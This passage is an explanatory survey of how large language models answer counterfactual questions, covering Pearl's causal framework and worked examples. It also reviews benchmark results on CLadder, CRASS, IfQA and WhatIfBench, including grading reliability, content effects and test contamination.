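# Counterfactual Reasoning in Large Language Models: Commonsense, Invented and Meaningless Causal Content

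## What is a counterfactual question, and how is it answered?

A counterfactual question asks what would have happened in a particular case if one fact had been different. Would this patient have recovered without the drug? Would the employee earn as much if she had left college early? The person asking knows how the case turned out, imagines one fact changed, and keeps everything that the change does not affect. Courts rely on such questions. In civil cases, according to *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018), a defendant is to blame for an injury if it would probably not have happened without the defendant's actions. Other uses include fault diagnosis and planning (Balke and Pearl, 2013, *Counterfactual Probabilities*).

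Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to predict what comes next in huge amounts of text. Because that text contains many statements about causes and effects, a model can answer a counterfactual question either by reasoning from the facts in the question or by repeating an association from its training text. Both methods give the same answer when the question is whether a lifelong smoker with lung cancer would probably have stayed healthy without cigarettes. To tell the methods apart, researchers write questions that invent causal links, reverse them, or replace the names of things with made-up words. A question about invented causes needs a right answer that doesn't depend on common knowledge, and most researchers use the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl to determine it.

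### Causal models and the ladder of causation

Pearl's basic object is the structural causal model. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it as four things taken together:

- a set U of background factors, which the model leaves unexplained;
- a set V of variables, which the model explains;
- a rule for each variable in V, which fixes its value from its direct causes and from background factors;
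- a probability distribution P(U) over the background factors.

The rules are deterministic, so all the uncertainty is in the background factors, U. Anyone who knew U for a particular case could compute everything else about it. In a medical study, U stands for whatever makes patients respond differently from one another.

A causal graph is a diagram of the model, with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. It contains less information than the model. An arrow from coffee to salary shows that coffee affects salary, but not whether coffee raises or lowers it, or whether coffee has this effect alone or only in combination with something else.

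An intervention, which Pearl writes as do(X = x), sets a variable X to a value x regardless of its usual causes. In the model, this means replacing the rule for X with the constant x and leaving the other rules unchanged. Intervening on a variable is different from observing it. Pearl gives the example of a shop that wants to know what would happen if it doubled a price. The shop cannot learn this from its sales records alone, because customers may have faced quite different conditions when the price was high in the past.

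Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, or rungs, of a "ladder of causation". Shrestha, Malberg and Groh (2025), in *From Causal Parrots to Causal Prophets?*, illustrate them with smoking:

- **Rung 1, association.** How common is lung cancer among smokers? In symbols, P(y | x), the probability of y among cases where X is x.
- **Rung 2, intervention.** If I stop smoking, will my risk of lung cancer go down? This calls for P(y | do(x)).
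- **Rung 3, counterfactual.** I have lung cancer. Would I have it if I had never smoked? This calls for P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, when in fact X was x′ and Y was y′.

A model that can answer questions on one rung can also answer those on lower rungs, but not necessarily those on higher ones. A drug trial, which is on rung 2, compares people who took the drug with people who did not, but nobody can observe what would have happened to the first group without the drug. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that, for almost every structural causal model, data from one rung do not determine the answers to questions on higher rungs.

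Balke and Pearl give an example in which Bob goes to 90% of the parties that Ann attends and stays away from 90% of those she misses. Tonight neither is there. Would Bob have come if Ann had? The answer depends on the rule behind his behaviour. If he misses Ann's parties only because he is sometimes ill or busy, the probability that he would have come is about 90%. But suppose he misses them only when he is angry with Ann, in which case he does the opposite of whatever she does. If he were angry tonight, he would have come, because Ann did not. He stayed away, so he is not angry, and the probability is 100%. Both cases have the same causal graph, an arrow from Ann to Bob, and the same frequencies. Even an experiment that sent Ann to a hundred parties could not tell them apart, because Bob would come to about ninety either way.

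In 2018, Pearl used the ladder to argue that systems that only fit observed data stay on rung 1, however well they fit it. His argument concerns what data can determine. It does not apply directly to a language model whose prompt states the causal rules, because the prompt supplies the information that the data lack. Whether the model uses that information still has to be tested.

### The three steps of an answer

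With a full structural causal model in hand, anyone can compute the answer to a counterfactual question in three steps.

1. **Abduction.** Infer the background factors from what happened. The prior P(u) becomes a posterior P(u | x′, y′).
2. **Action.** Make the change: replace the rule for X with the constant x.
3. **Prediction.** Recompute the effects of X, using the altered rules and the inferred background factors.

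Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, compares this to updating history, bending its course as little as possible, and predicting what follows.

Abduction separates a counterfactual from an intervention, because the imagined case keeps the background factors of the real one. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, test this with a simple linear problem, Y = βX + U. If β = 2 and a person has X = 3 and Y = 7, her background factor U must be 1. Had X been 5, Y would have been 2 × 5 + 1 = 11. A forecaster who knew nothing about her and assumed the average U of zero would have predicted 10 for X = 5.

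Here one observation pins U down exactly. More often the evidence only makes some values of U likelier than others, and then one computes the outcome for every possible value and weights each by its posterior probability. Gendron, Witbrock and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Causal Inference in Natural Language with Large Language Models*, write this as:

P(Y | do(x), x′, y′) = Σ_u P(Y | do(x), u) · P(u | x′, y′)

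The term P(u | x′, y′) comes from abduction, do(x) is the action, and P(Y | do(x), u) is the prediction for one value of u. On the left-hand side, x′ and y′ describe what really happened, while x and Y belong to the imagined case, so x and x′ can be different values of the same variable without contradiction.

*A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) sets out how both lower rungs are special cases of this procedure. Without the action step, the result is an association, and without abduction, which leaves the prior P(u) unchanged, it is the effect of an intervention. Someone who forgets abduction therefore still gets a plausible number, but it is the answer to a rung 2 question. Abduction is tempting to skip because it means running the rules backwards from effects to causes, and *Chaotic and complex dynamics expose the limits of counterfactual reasoning* describes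 it as the most computationally demanding of the three steps.

Pearl gives an example of how much the two answers can differ. A fire needs both a struck match and oxygen, and two independent fair coin flips determine whether each is present. If an experimenter strikes a match, a fire starts whenever there is oxygen, which is half the time. If we know only that no fire is burning, we can rule out one of the four equally likely combinations, the one with both match and oxygen. Only one of the remaining three includes oxygen, so the probability that striking a match would have started a fire is 1/3. If a single coin flip determines both, the absence of fire means that both are missing, so the counterfactual answer drops to 0, while the interventional answer is still 1/2.

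It also matters exactly what we know about the case. Go back to the two independent coins and add the fact that nobody struck a match. The counterfactual answer rises to 1/2 again, because the missing match fully accounts for the missing fire, which now reveals nothing about the oxygen. (Pearl's formal definition includes that extra fact, but his calculation of 1/3 leaves it out.)

### A worked case: coffee and salary

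Gendron and colleagues print a question that is small enough to do by hand. It comes from CLadder, a large set of causal questions, and its causal links are invented. There are four yes-or-no variables: a hidden factor H, living near a college N, drinking coffee C, and a high salary S. Two rules connect them:

- C = H or N. The hidden factor or a nearby college causes coffee drinking.
- S = H or C. The hidden factor or coffee drinking causes a high salary.

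The causal graph has arrows from H to both C and S, from N to C, and from C to S. The question is whether an employee who lives near a college and whose hidden factor is inactive would have a high salary if they drank coffee instead of not drinking it.

Abduction takes no work, because the question already gives H = 0. The action sets C = 1. For the prediction, S = 0 or 1, which is 1, and the answer is yes. With C = 0 the salary would have been low, so for this person coffee makes all the difference. (GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered no, having treated the "or" as an "and".)

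Under this question's rules, a person who lives near a college already drinks coffee, so the premise is not contrary to fact. The question also reveals the hidden factor, so a solver only has to apply a rule to given values. CLadder classifies the question as rung 3, but answering it does not require abduction, the step that distinguishes rung 3 from rung 2.

If H stays hidden, the example needs abduction again. Suppose H is active in 30% of people, whether or not they live near a college. This prior of 0.3 is assumed here for the arithmetic and does not come from Gendron and colleagues. Would a coffee drinker with a high salary still have had a high salary without coffee?

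Setting C = 0 turns the salary rule into S = H, so the answer is the probability that her hidden factor is active. That probability depends on where she lives.

If she lives near a college, that alone is enough to cause the coffee, and the coffee alone is enough to cause the salary. We would have seen both whether H was active or inactive, so seeing them doesn't change the probability of H, which stays at 0.3. In the formula, the two terms of the sum are 1 × 0.3 for H active and 0 × 0.7 for H inactive, which add up to 0.3.

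If she lives far from any college, only the hidden factor H can have made her drink coffee, so H must be active. She would therefore have had the high salary anyway, and the answer is 1.

If we do not know whether she lives near a college, we also need the share of people who do, which we will assume is half (another invented figure). Coffee drinkers then make up 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 of the population. The hidden factor is active in 0.3 of the population, all of them coffee drinkers, so the answer is 0.3 / 0.65, or about 0.46.

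The same little world gives quite different answers on the other rungs:

| Question | Rung | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Among people who do not drink coffee, what share has a high salary? | 1 | 0 |
| If someone stopped everybody from drinking coffee, what share would have a high salary? | 2 | 0.3 |
| A coffee drinker near a college has a high salary. How likely is it that she would have had it without coffee? | 3 | 0.3 |
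| A coffee drinker far from any college has a high salary. How likely is it that she would have had it without coffee? | 3 | 1 |

The association is 0 because the only people who go without coffee are those with no college nearby and no active hidden factor, and they all earn low salaries under the salary rule. A solver who skips abduction would give the interventional answer, 0.3, to both counterfactual questions. This happens to be correct for people who live near a college but is badly wrong for those who don't. On a test made up entirely of people who live near colleges, this solver would give the same answers as a competent one.

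### One structure, four kinds of content

Every number in this calculation stays the same if "coffee" and the other variable names are replaced with different words. Yu and Zhou (2026), in *Caliper*, state formally that a solver that works only from the causal model and the question must give the same answer after the variables are renamed. If a language model's answer changes, the change must come from the wording. A difference in accuracy that arises this way is a content effect.

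In the simplest structure, X causes Y, nothing else causes Y, and both occurred. Would Y have occurred without X? According to the rule, the answer is no, whatever X and Y are. The table shows four versions of this structure, made up for illustration. It also gives the answer a model would reach from its parametric knowledge (what it stored in its weights during training) and the accuracy to expect if it relied on that knowledge alone.

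| Content | Stated rule | Question | Answer from memory | Expected accuracy of recall alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | Lack of sleep causes muddled thinking. | Ana slept too little and her thinking was muddled. Would it have been muddled after a full night's sleep? | No | High |
| Fictive links | Lack of sleep causes rain the next day. | Ana slept too little and it rained. Would it have rained after a full night's sleep? | Yes, since sleep has no effect on rain | About chance |
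| Contradicted links | Lack of sleep causes clear thinking. | Ana slept too little and her thinking was clear. Would it have been clear after a full night's sleep? | Yes | Below chance |
| Meaningless names | Brell causes tovin. | There was brell and there was tovin. Would there have been tovin without brell? | None | About chance |

A model that only recalls facts should do well on the commonsense version. With meaningless names, it has nothing to recall and can only guess, so its accuracy on yes-or-no questions should be about 50%. When the causal links contradict common sense, the answer it recalls is wrong, so its accuracy should fall below 50%.

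For fictive links, a model that answers from memory has only the information that sleep and rain are unrelated, so it should answer that it would have rained regardless. That answer is wrong for the story in the table. But if the story includes another cause of rain, such as a storm front that had already arrived, then by the story's own rules it would have rained regardless, and the answer is right. If a set has equal numbers of both kinds of question, answering from memory scores about chance. In an unbalanced set it could score well above or below chance, and the score would depend more on the mix of questions than on the model.

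A model that only computes its answers should do equally well on all four versions. Equal scores are evidence of causal reasoning only if they are above 50%, because a model that guesses every answer would score 50% on all four.

Real models may not fit either type exactly. A model might compute the answer when the calculation is short and rely on memory when it is long, in which case its accuracy would drop once the calculation passed some length. The four versions also differ in how strong the evidence from them is. Made-up words may make a sentence harder to follow, so a drop in accuracy on meaningless names could have nothing to do with recall. Contradicted links use ordinary words in ordinary sentences, and if accuracy on balanced questions falls below chance there, a wrong association is by far the most likely cause.

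The labels vary from paper to paper. Several authors call fictive links "anti-commonsensical", although the term suggests contradicted links. Shrestha and colleagues, for example, make such questions by replacing the effect with an unrelated noun, so that smoking causes ice cream sales instead of lung cancer. Common knowledge includes no claim about smoking and ice cream sales that this link could contradict. For what they call the nonsensical version, they replace both cause and effect with random four-letter words.

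### CLadder

Much of the evidence on language models comes from CLadder, a 2023 dataset. Yu and Zhou describe it as roughly 10,000 yes-or-no questions across the three rungs, each based on a structural causal model. A program calculates the answers, so they don't depend on anyone's opinions about the subject matter. The causal graphs are small, with three or four variables according to Gendron and colleagues. Shrestha and colleagues count equal numbers of yes and no answers among the commonsense questions, so random guessing would score 50% on them.

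Most questions give probabilities that the solver must combine. One question on rung 1 is about a husband who sets the alarm clock on 73% of days. On 40% of all days he sets it and it rings, and on 10% he doesn't set it but it rings anyway. Is the alarm more likely to ring when he has set it? Yes, because it rings on about 55% of the days he sets it (0.40 / 0.73) and about 37% of the days he doesn't (0.10 / 0.27).

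One rung 2 question is whether a manager's signature on a termination letter will decrease an employee's chance of being fired. If the CEO wants to fire people, the chance is 43% without the signature and 81% with it. If the CEO doesn't, the chance is 63% without it and 98% with it. Because the CEO's wishes influence both the manager and the firing, the solver must compare the chances with and without the signature separately for each case, then average the differences. The signature raises the chance in both cases, so the answer is no.

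Yu and Zhou list ten query types:

| Rung | Query type | What it asks, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marginal probability | How likely is Y overall? |
| 1 | Correlation | Is Y likelier when we see X? |
| 1 | Explaining away | Does one cause become less likely once we know that another cause of the same effect was present? |
| 2 | Average treatment effect | Does setting X change Y on average? |
| 2 | Collider bias | Is a link causal if it shows up only among cases chosen for a shared effect? |
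| 2 | Backdoor adjustment | Which other variables must we hold fixed to measure the effect of X? |
| 3 | Effect of treatment on the treated | For those who had X, what difference did it make? |
| 3 | Natural direct effect | How much does X change Y other than through a given intermediate variable? |
| 3 | Natural indirect effect | How much does X change Y through that intermediate variable? |
| 3 | Deterministic counterfactual | Given exact rules and the facts of one case, what would have happened? |

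Shrestha and colleagues speak of nine types. They leave out backdoor adjustment, on the ground that it requires no formal calculation.

The coffee question is a deterministic counterfactual, the only type on rung 3 that concerns a single case. The other three types concern groups, and they belong on rung 3 because they compare what happened to some people with what would have happened to the same people under other conditions. An overall CLadder score combines all ten question types, most of which are not counterfactual, so it measures causal reasoning in general. Only the rung 3 results are specific to counterfactual questions, and among those only the deterministic results cover single cases.

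CLadder has three kinds of content: commonsense, fictive links and meaningless names. It has no separate part for links that contradict common knowledge, but some of these appear in the commonsense part, because "commonsense" there describes which things affect each other, not whether one raises or lowers the other. Shrestha and colleagues reproduce a question that gives the probability of high infant mortality as 88% for infants whose mothers do not smoke and 64% for infants whose mothers do. It then asks whether, for the infants of smokers, high mortality would have been less likely had the mother not smoked. These numbers contradict the familiar link between smoking and infant mortality, so a model that relied on memory would be misled. Such questions lower the score that recall alone could reach on the commonsense part, and so narrow the expected gap between that part and the others,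 even for a model that only recalls.

### Other uses of the word

A question's grammar is a poor guide to its rung. "What would happen if we doubled the price?" belongs on rung 2, even though it sounds hypothetical, because it concerns the effect of an action and doesn't look back at a particular case.

Everyday what-if questions look back at a case but leave the causal rules unstated. Pearl asks whether Kennedy would be alive had Oswald not shot him. Answering requires knowledge about presidents, bullets and other dangers to Kennedy's life. In an example from Miller and colleagues, John caught the flu at a gathering and is in bed; had he stayed away, he would now be at his grandmother's, eating cake. That answer depends on knowing John's plans, which can't be inferred from the flu. CRASS, a set of 274 multiple-choice questions that Yu and Zhou also use, consists of everyday what-if questions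 like these, with no causal model attached. The right answer is the one a sensible person would pick, and recalling facts about the world is part of the task. High accuracy on such questions is useful, but it cannot separate recall from computation as the four kinds of content can.

Some researchers also use "counterfactual" for familiar tasks under changed rules, such as arithmetic in base 9, where 7 + 5 = 13. Such a task doesn't start from an observed case, so there are no background factors to infer and no event that could have gone differently.

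## How well do models answer everyday counterfactual questions?

Everyday what-if questions don't state the causal rules, so a language model has to recall them before it can apply them. A wrong answer can therefore come from a missing fact as easily as from bad reasoning.

A program can't compute the right answers to everyday counterfactual questions, as it can for CLadder. Each question in CRASS, a multiple-choice test, therefore has only one sensible option. The answers in IfQA are names, dates and numbers that follow from facts in Wikipedia. WhatIfBench, a test from 2026, grades long explanations and has no single right answers. Recent models mostly score around 90% on CRASS and IfQA, but only 52% to 65% on WhatIfBench.

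### CRASS: choosing the sensible outcome

Frohberg and Binder published CRASS, the Counterfactual Reasoning Assessment, in 2022. According to *Causality for Large Language Models* (2024), each of its 274 items has a premise, a changed condition and three possible outcomes, one of them correct. (Yu and Zhou count four options, so pure guessing would score either a third or a quarter.) Here is an item of this form, made up for illustration:

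> A glass falls on a stone floor and breaks. What would have happened if it had fallen on a pillow?
> (a) It would have stayed whole.
> (b) The pillow would have broken.
> (c) The stone floor would have been soft.

People get about 98% of the real items right. In 2023, Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues reported in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, scored about 92%, which was about 20 points above the previous best reported result.

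Other results from the same year make that achievement look less impressive. *INSTRUCTEVAL* (Chia, Hong and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and a range of open models. *Orca 2* (2023), a paper on small models that learn from the answers of larger ones, reports scores for several more. The table gives model sizes in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

| Model | Tested by | CRASS accuracy |
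|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | *Orca 2* | 94.5% |
| Flan-UL2, 20 billion | Chia and colleagues | 94.2% |
| GPT-4 | Kıcıman and colleagues | about 92% |
| Flan-T5, 3 billion | Chia and colleagues | 91.2% |
| ChatGPT | Chia and colleagues | 90.5% |
| ChatGPT | *Orca 2* | 85.8% |
| LLaMA-2-Chat, 70 billion | *Orca 2* | 74.8% |
| Dolly V2, 12 billion | Chia and colleagues | 35.8% |

Flan-T5 did slightly better than ChatGPT on CRASS, although it is tiny by current standards and was far behind ChatGPT on the other tests that Chia and colleagues ran. It scored 49% on general knowledge, compared with ChatGPT's 70%, and solved none of the programming problems, while ChatGPT solved 48%.

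Before it was trained on a large collection of worked tasks (instruction training), the model scored only 31%, about what guessing would give. It may already have had the knowledge and only needed to learn how to answer a question, or some of the training tasks may have resembled CRASS. Either way, a model can do well on these items without being good at much else.

The two ChatGPT scores differ by almost five points, or about 13 items. *Orca 2* attributes a similar discrepancy on another test to different versions of ChatGPT or different prompts. Gaps of a few points between models on CRASS therefore mean little. Nine open-weight models from 2024–2026 scored about 83% to 96% in Yu and Zhou's tests, and the best was only about seven items below the human score.

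### IfQA: real facts under a false premise

For *IfQA*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) paid 188 crowdworkers to write more than 3,800 questions, each with an "if" clause that changes something about the world. The workers based most of the questions on Wikipedia passages that the researchers had selected using keywords such as "because" and "lead to". Other workers then checked the questions and answers.

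One question asks which mountain would be the highest if Mount Everest dropped by 300 metres. The solver has to subtract 300 from Everest's height of 8,848 metres and compare the result, 8,548 metres, with the heights of other mountains. The answer is K2, at 8,611 metres. A model that only recalls the usual answer would say Everest.

The first results were poor. GPT-3 got 25% of answers right from memory, scored by exact match, which accepts only answers on a prepared list. It reached 27% with chain of thought, where the model writes out its reasoning before answering. The score rose to 46% when the researchers gave GPT-3 passages they found by searching Wikipedia.

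Yu and colleagues also trained a smaller system, FiD, to read retrieved passages. In the 540 cases where the search had found the right passage, FiD answered only 225 correctly, or 42%, so finding the facts was only part of the difficulty.

By 2026, IfQA had become easy for leading models. The six that Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested in *The Illusion of What If* all scored between 89.7% and 93.0%. These scores are only roughly comparable with GPT-3's in 2023, because GPT-3's score depended heavily on whether it had passages to read, and Wang and colleagues do not describe their set-up for this test.

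Some of the official answers are also debatable, so the last few points of a model's score are less informative. One question asks which team LeBron James would have played for in 2018–2019 had he not gone to the Los Angeles Lakers. The official answer is the Cleveland Cavaliers, his previous team. But according to the Wikipedia passage, he had already opted out of his Cleveland contract and was free to sign with anyone. If we change only his move to the Lakers and what follows from it, he is still a free agent, and the passage doesn't establish which team he would have chosen.

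Another question concerns a video game released in North America in 1999 and in Europe in 2001. If the North American release had coincided with the European one, in what year did the game come out in Europe? Yu and colleagues count 1999 as correct and treat FiD's answer, 2001, as a failure of counterfactual reasoning. But read literally, the question changes only the North American date, so 2001 is the better answer.

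Many other IfQA questions need only a little arithmetic. For example, if 7-Eleven, with stores in 17 countries, had expanded to five more, it would have been in 22. Answering this involves changing a fact, but not working out what the change would cause. A high IfQA score shows that a model can accept a false premise and combine it with real facts, which is less demanding than tracing the premise's consequences.

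### The Illusion of What If: long answers

Wang and colleagues built WhatIfBench to test that tracing. It has 220 broad questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become widely used. The researchers collected 611 candidates from places where people discuss such questions for fun, including the xkcd *What If* column, Quora and an alternate history forum. They kept 36% and rewrote many of those. In the final set, 113 questions are about science and technology, 79 are about history and society, and 28 are about both.

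The six models wrote free-form answers, which GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that was not among the six, then graded in three steps.

1. **Drawing the graph.** GPT-5.4 splits the answer into single claims and draws arrows between them. It labels each arrow as causal (a cause, condition, result or consequence) or as something else, such as a contrast.
2. **Checking the links.** For each causal arrow, GPT-5.4 decides whether the answer explicitly supports that link in that direction. Its instructions are to say no when in doubt. It must also reject links that only outside knowledge would support.
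3. **Applying a rubric.** Each question has its own list of criteria, such as staying true to the premise, naming the main mechanisms and admitting uncertainty. GPT-5.4 gives the answer 1 to 10 points on each.

The process score is the share of causal links that pass the second step. The rubric score is the average number of points, as a percentage of 10. The final score is the mean of the two:

Final = ½ × (supported causal links / all causal links) + ½ × (average points / 10)

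The table sets these scores beside the same models' results on IfQA.

| Model | IfQA | Process score | Rubric score | WhatIfBench final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.6% | 65.9% | 63.3% | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.9% | 63.4% | 54.8% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 90.0% | 60.4% | 52.2% | 56.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90.4% | 55.8% | 54.5% | 55.1% |
| Qwen3-Max | 93.0% | 58.1% | 46.5% | 52.3% |
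| GLM-5.1 | 89.7% | 54.1% | 49.9% | 52.0% |

Nobody has yet published scores on CRASS, IfQA or WhatIfBench for models released in the second half of 2026.

Every model did worse on history and society than on science and technology, with process scores 8 to 16 points lower. Wang and colleagues suggest that physical and technical mechanisms are more stable, while social consequences depend on institutions and the reactions of many different people.

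They also looked at what went wrong in weak answers, those with a final score below 60. One answer can have several faults.

| Fault | Meaning | GPT-5.5 | Other five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal gap | A link lacks support, or a step between cause and effect is missing | 49.3% | 59.9–70.3% |
| Fragmentation | The chain of consequences breaks off | 42.0% | 37.0–55.3% |
| Missing mechanism | The answer has too little detail on how one thing leads to another | 18.8% | 29.7–57.2% |
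| Rubric misalignment | The answer fails the question's own criteria | 15.9% | 27.5–54.5% |
| Premise drift | The answer departs from the imagined world | 14.5% | 30.3–38.8% |

An answer about a world without smartphones would show premise drift if people in it still ordered taxis by app. The table has no row for reversed causes, but a causal link that runs the wrong way fails the second grading step. The percentages cover only weak answers, so they don't show how often each fault occurs overall. GPT-5.5 probably had fewer weak answers.

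### How far to trust the grades

The language model GPT-5.4 produces all these scores by drawing the graph, checking it and applying the rubric. Its scores could be biased towards the top-ranked model, GPT-5.5, because OpenAI makes both, so Wang and colleagues repeated the grading with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. The ranking stayed the same, and the final scores changed by 0.6 points on average. Claude Sonnet 5 gave GPT-5.5 a slightly higher score than GPT-5.4 did, and gave Claude Opus 4.7, also from Anthropic, a slightly lower one.

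The automatic final scores also correlate fairly well with human ones, at 0.83, compared with 0.94 between human graders. Answers that only restated the question scored 6%, and asking GPT-5.5 for longer or shorter answers changed its score by less than a point.

The absolute scores are harder to interpret than the ranking. Human auditors judged 93% to 95% of the causal relations in the graphs to be valid, whereas GPT-5.4 accepted only 54% to 66% of causal links on average. The auditors probably applied a looser standard than GPT-5.4, which was instructed to answer no when in doubt. If so, a human reader might accept many of the rejected links as implied. The process score also doesn't check whether a link is true, so a false causal claim passes if the answer states it clearly.

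Another problem with the rubric is that answers can lose points for omitting things the prompt didn't ask for. One example in the paper asks what would have happened if American women had flown combat missions in the Second World War. The answer predicted a small military effect and a large social one, and it got 25 out of 50 points. It got 3 out of 10 on one criterion because it didn't explain what earlier change would have led the armed forces to accept women. It also lost points for not comparing the case with Soviet women pilots. The prompt had asked only for a careful and direct answer.

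The first of these deductions conflicts with the standard account of counterfactuals. Pearl's action step sets the changed fact regardless of its usual causes, so a solver may suppose that women flew and work out what follows. Historians often want a plausible explanation of how the change came about, but leaving it out makes an answer incomplete as alternate history without making the counterfactual reasoning wrong.

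It is also unclear what would count as a good score on WhatIfBench, because Wang and colleagues graded no human answers to provide a baseline like the 98% on CRASS. The six models' final scores correlate closely with their ranking on a general measure, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a rank correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.09 for IfQA). Wang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the two tests capture different abilities. It could also mean that WhatIfBench largely measures how knowledgeable and thorough a model is in general.

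Despite these doubts, the faults matter to someone who relies on such an answer. If an explanation jumps from a premise to a distant consequence, the reader cannot check the steps in between, even if the model could have supplied them.

### Why high scores and weak answers are compatible

In the glass example, a model can choose option (a) without working out why the glass broke on stone, because pillows and unbroken glasses tend to appear together in ordinary text and the other options are absurd. In Yu and Zhou's tests, a correct answer required no written explanation. For each CRASS option, the researchers averaged the log probabilities that the model gave to the pieces of text in it, and counted the option with the highest average as the model's answer.

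Scores can look quite different when models have to infer the outcome themselves instead of choosing from options. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this with CRASS items in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*. They scored the results by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both omissions and wrong additions. GPT-5 reached 88.0, but Meta's Llama 4 Scout reached only 63.5, even though the models were given the correct causal graph and the changed fact. Llama 4 Scout picked the right option 82.8% of the time in Yu and Zhou's test. F1 is not a percentage of correct answers, so the 19-point gap between its two scores is only a rough guide to how much the options help.

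Models are even worse at explaining outcomes, a long-standing weakness. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mondorf and Plank, 2024), a survey of research on how models reason, describes a 2022 experiment in which Collins and colleagues asked people and GPT-3 to explain odd events, such as a window that did not break when a rock hit it. People did clearly better, especially when the experimenters restricted the use of common nouns, which forced less familiar explanations.

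Longer answers also have more steps that can be wrong. If a model got each causal step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would score 95% on one-step questions, but only about 60% of its ten-step explanations would be free of errors (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). This is a reason to distrust long chains, but it doesn't explain the low process scores on WhatIfBench, which are averaged over links and so don't fall just because a chain is long. Those scores are low because each link has to be explicit in the text, which CRASS and IfQA don't require.

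### Old questions in the training data

CRASS has been public for years, and according to *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) its questions are part of BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests. A model trained on web text may have seen the questions together with their answers. *Orca 2* reports that this could not be ruled out for the LLaMA-2 models, because detailed information about their training data was not available. It is not known how much such exposure contributes to a 95% score on CRASS.

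The rise in IfQA scores from 46% or less to about 90% could be because newer models recall more of Wikipedia, handle false premises better, or were trained on the questions, which have been public since 2023. Recalling Wikipedia is a legitimate part of the task, but the scores don't show how much of the rise comes from that and how much from recalling the questions. Test questions written from recent news avoid this problem until later models are trained on them.

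WhatIfBench is newer, but its questions come from public websites where people have often posted answers. The models may well have read some of those discussions. That would tend to raise their scores, so it cannot explain why the scores are low.

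## Does accuracy fall when the causal links are invented?

Unlike everyday what-if questions, CLadder's questions state the causal rules or probabilities, so researchers can replace familiar causal links with invented ones and compare models' accuracy. In tests since 2023, accuracy with invented links has usually been within a few points of accuracy with familiar ones, and is sometimes higher.

A model would produce this pattern if it reasoned from the stated rules, guessed, or used a shortcut that works whatever the variables are called. To choose between these explanations, we need to know how high the scores are and which types of question they cover.

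### GPT-4 on exact rules

Gendron and colleagues tested language models on CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals, where exact rules and the facts of a single case settle the answer. According to *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025), CLadder has 1,422 such questions. GPT-4 got these scores:

| Prompt | Commonsense | Fictive links | Meaningless names |
|---|---|---|---|
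| Plain question | 61.3% | 58.3% | 59.8% |
| Causal prompt | 63.5% | 65.8% | 60.1% |

Gendron and colleagues saw little sign of bias towards prior knowledge. The differences between the three kinds of content are small, but the evidence is limited. The standard error of a score, the typical size of its random error, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for an accuracy of p on n questions. If GPT-4 answered all 1,422 questions and a third were of each kind, the standard error is about 2.2 points for each score and about 3.2 points for the difference between two scores. Researchers usually want a difference of at least two standard errors before they treat it as real.

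With the plain question, GPT-4 scored 3.0 points lower on fictive links than on commonsense content, a difference of less than one standard error. The only change that passes the threshold is GPT-4's 7.5-point rise on fictive links with the causal prompt. That rise made fictive links the easiest kind of content instead of the hardest, which would be odd if GPT-4 strongly and consistently favoured familiar links.

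Most of the other models scored near 50%, so their similar scores could simply mean that they were guessing. A little algebra shows how far this problem reaches. Suppose a model correctly computes a share c of the answers and takes the rest from memory. Its memory is right with probability m on commonsense questions, but only half the time on fictive ones. Then:

Commonsense accuracy = c + (1 − c) × m

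Fictive accuracy = c + (1 − c) × ½

Gap = (1 − c) × (m − ½)

The gap disappears if c is 1, because the model then computes every answer. It also disappears if m is ½, because memory is then no more accurate than guessing, so a model could take every answer from memory and still show no content effect.

For GPT-4 with the plain question, the fictive score of 58.3% implies a c of about 17%, and the 3-point gap implies an m of about 54%. Within two standard errors, the true gap could be as large as 9 points, which would raise m to 61%. The scores are therefore consistent with GPT-4 computing about one answer in six and taking all the others from an unreliable memory.

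Memory may be of little use on these questions anyway. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, trained random forests, simple classifiers made of many decision trees, to predict CLadder's answers. One classifier, given the probabilities in each question and a numerical summary of its wording, correctly predicted 84% of the answers about average treatment effects but only 52% of those about deterministic counterfactuals. If certain topics had reliably gone with certain answers, the classifier could have learned that. A better classifier might find more, but the result suggests that a model relying on familiar topics would score about 50% on deterministic counterfactuals even with commonsense content. Its accuracy then could not fall much further when the links became fictive.

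### What a correct graph does not fix

Gendron and colleagues also looked for the step at which the answers went wrong. In their method, a model first builds a causal graph from the text and then reasons with it. Supplying the true graph helped only some models, but it should have helped all of them if building the graph were the main difficulty. Gendron and colleagues therefore concluded that the main difficulty was the last step, computing effects from their causes.

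GPT-4o's mistake on the coffee question, where it read "or" as "and", is a failure of this kind. Supplying the true causal graph can't prevent it, because both words give the same arrows. The experiment with supplied graphs therefore shows that models go wrong after they have the graph, but it doesn't show whether they misread the rule or read it correctly and then miscalculate. The coffee mistake also doesn't depend on the link being invented, since a model that confuses "or" with "and" will get the same question wrong if it is about smoking and cancer.

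### Thirteen models on matched questions

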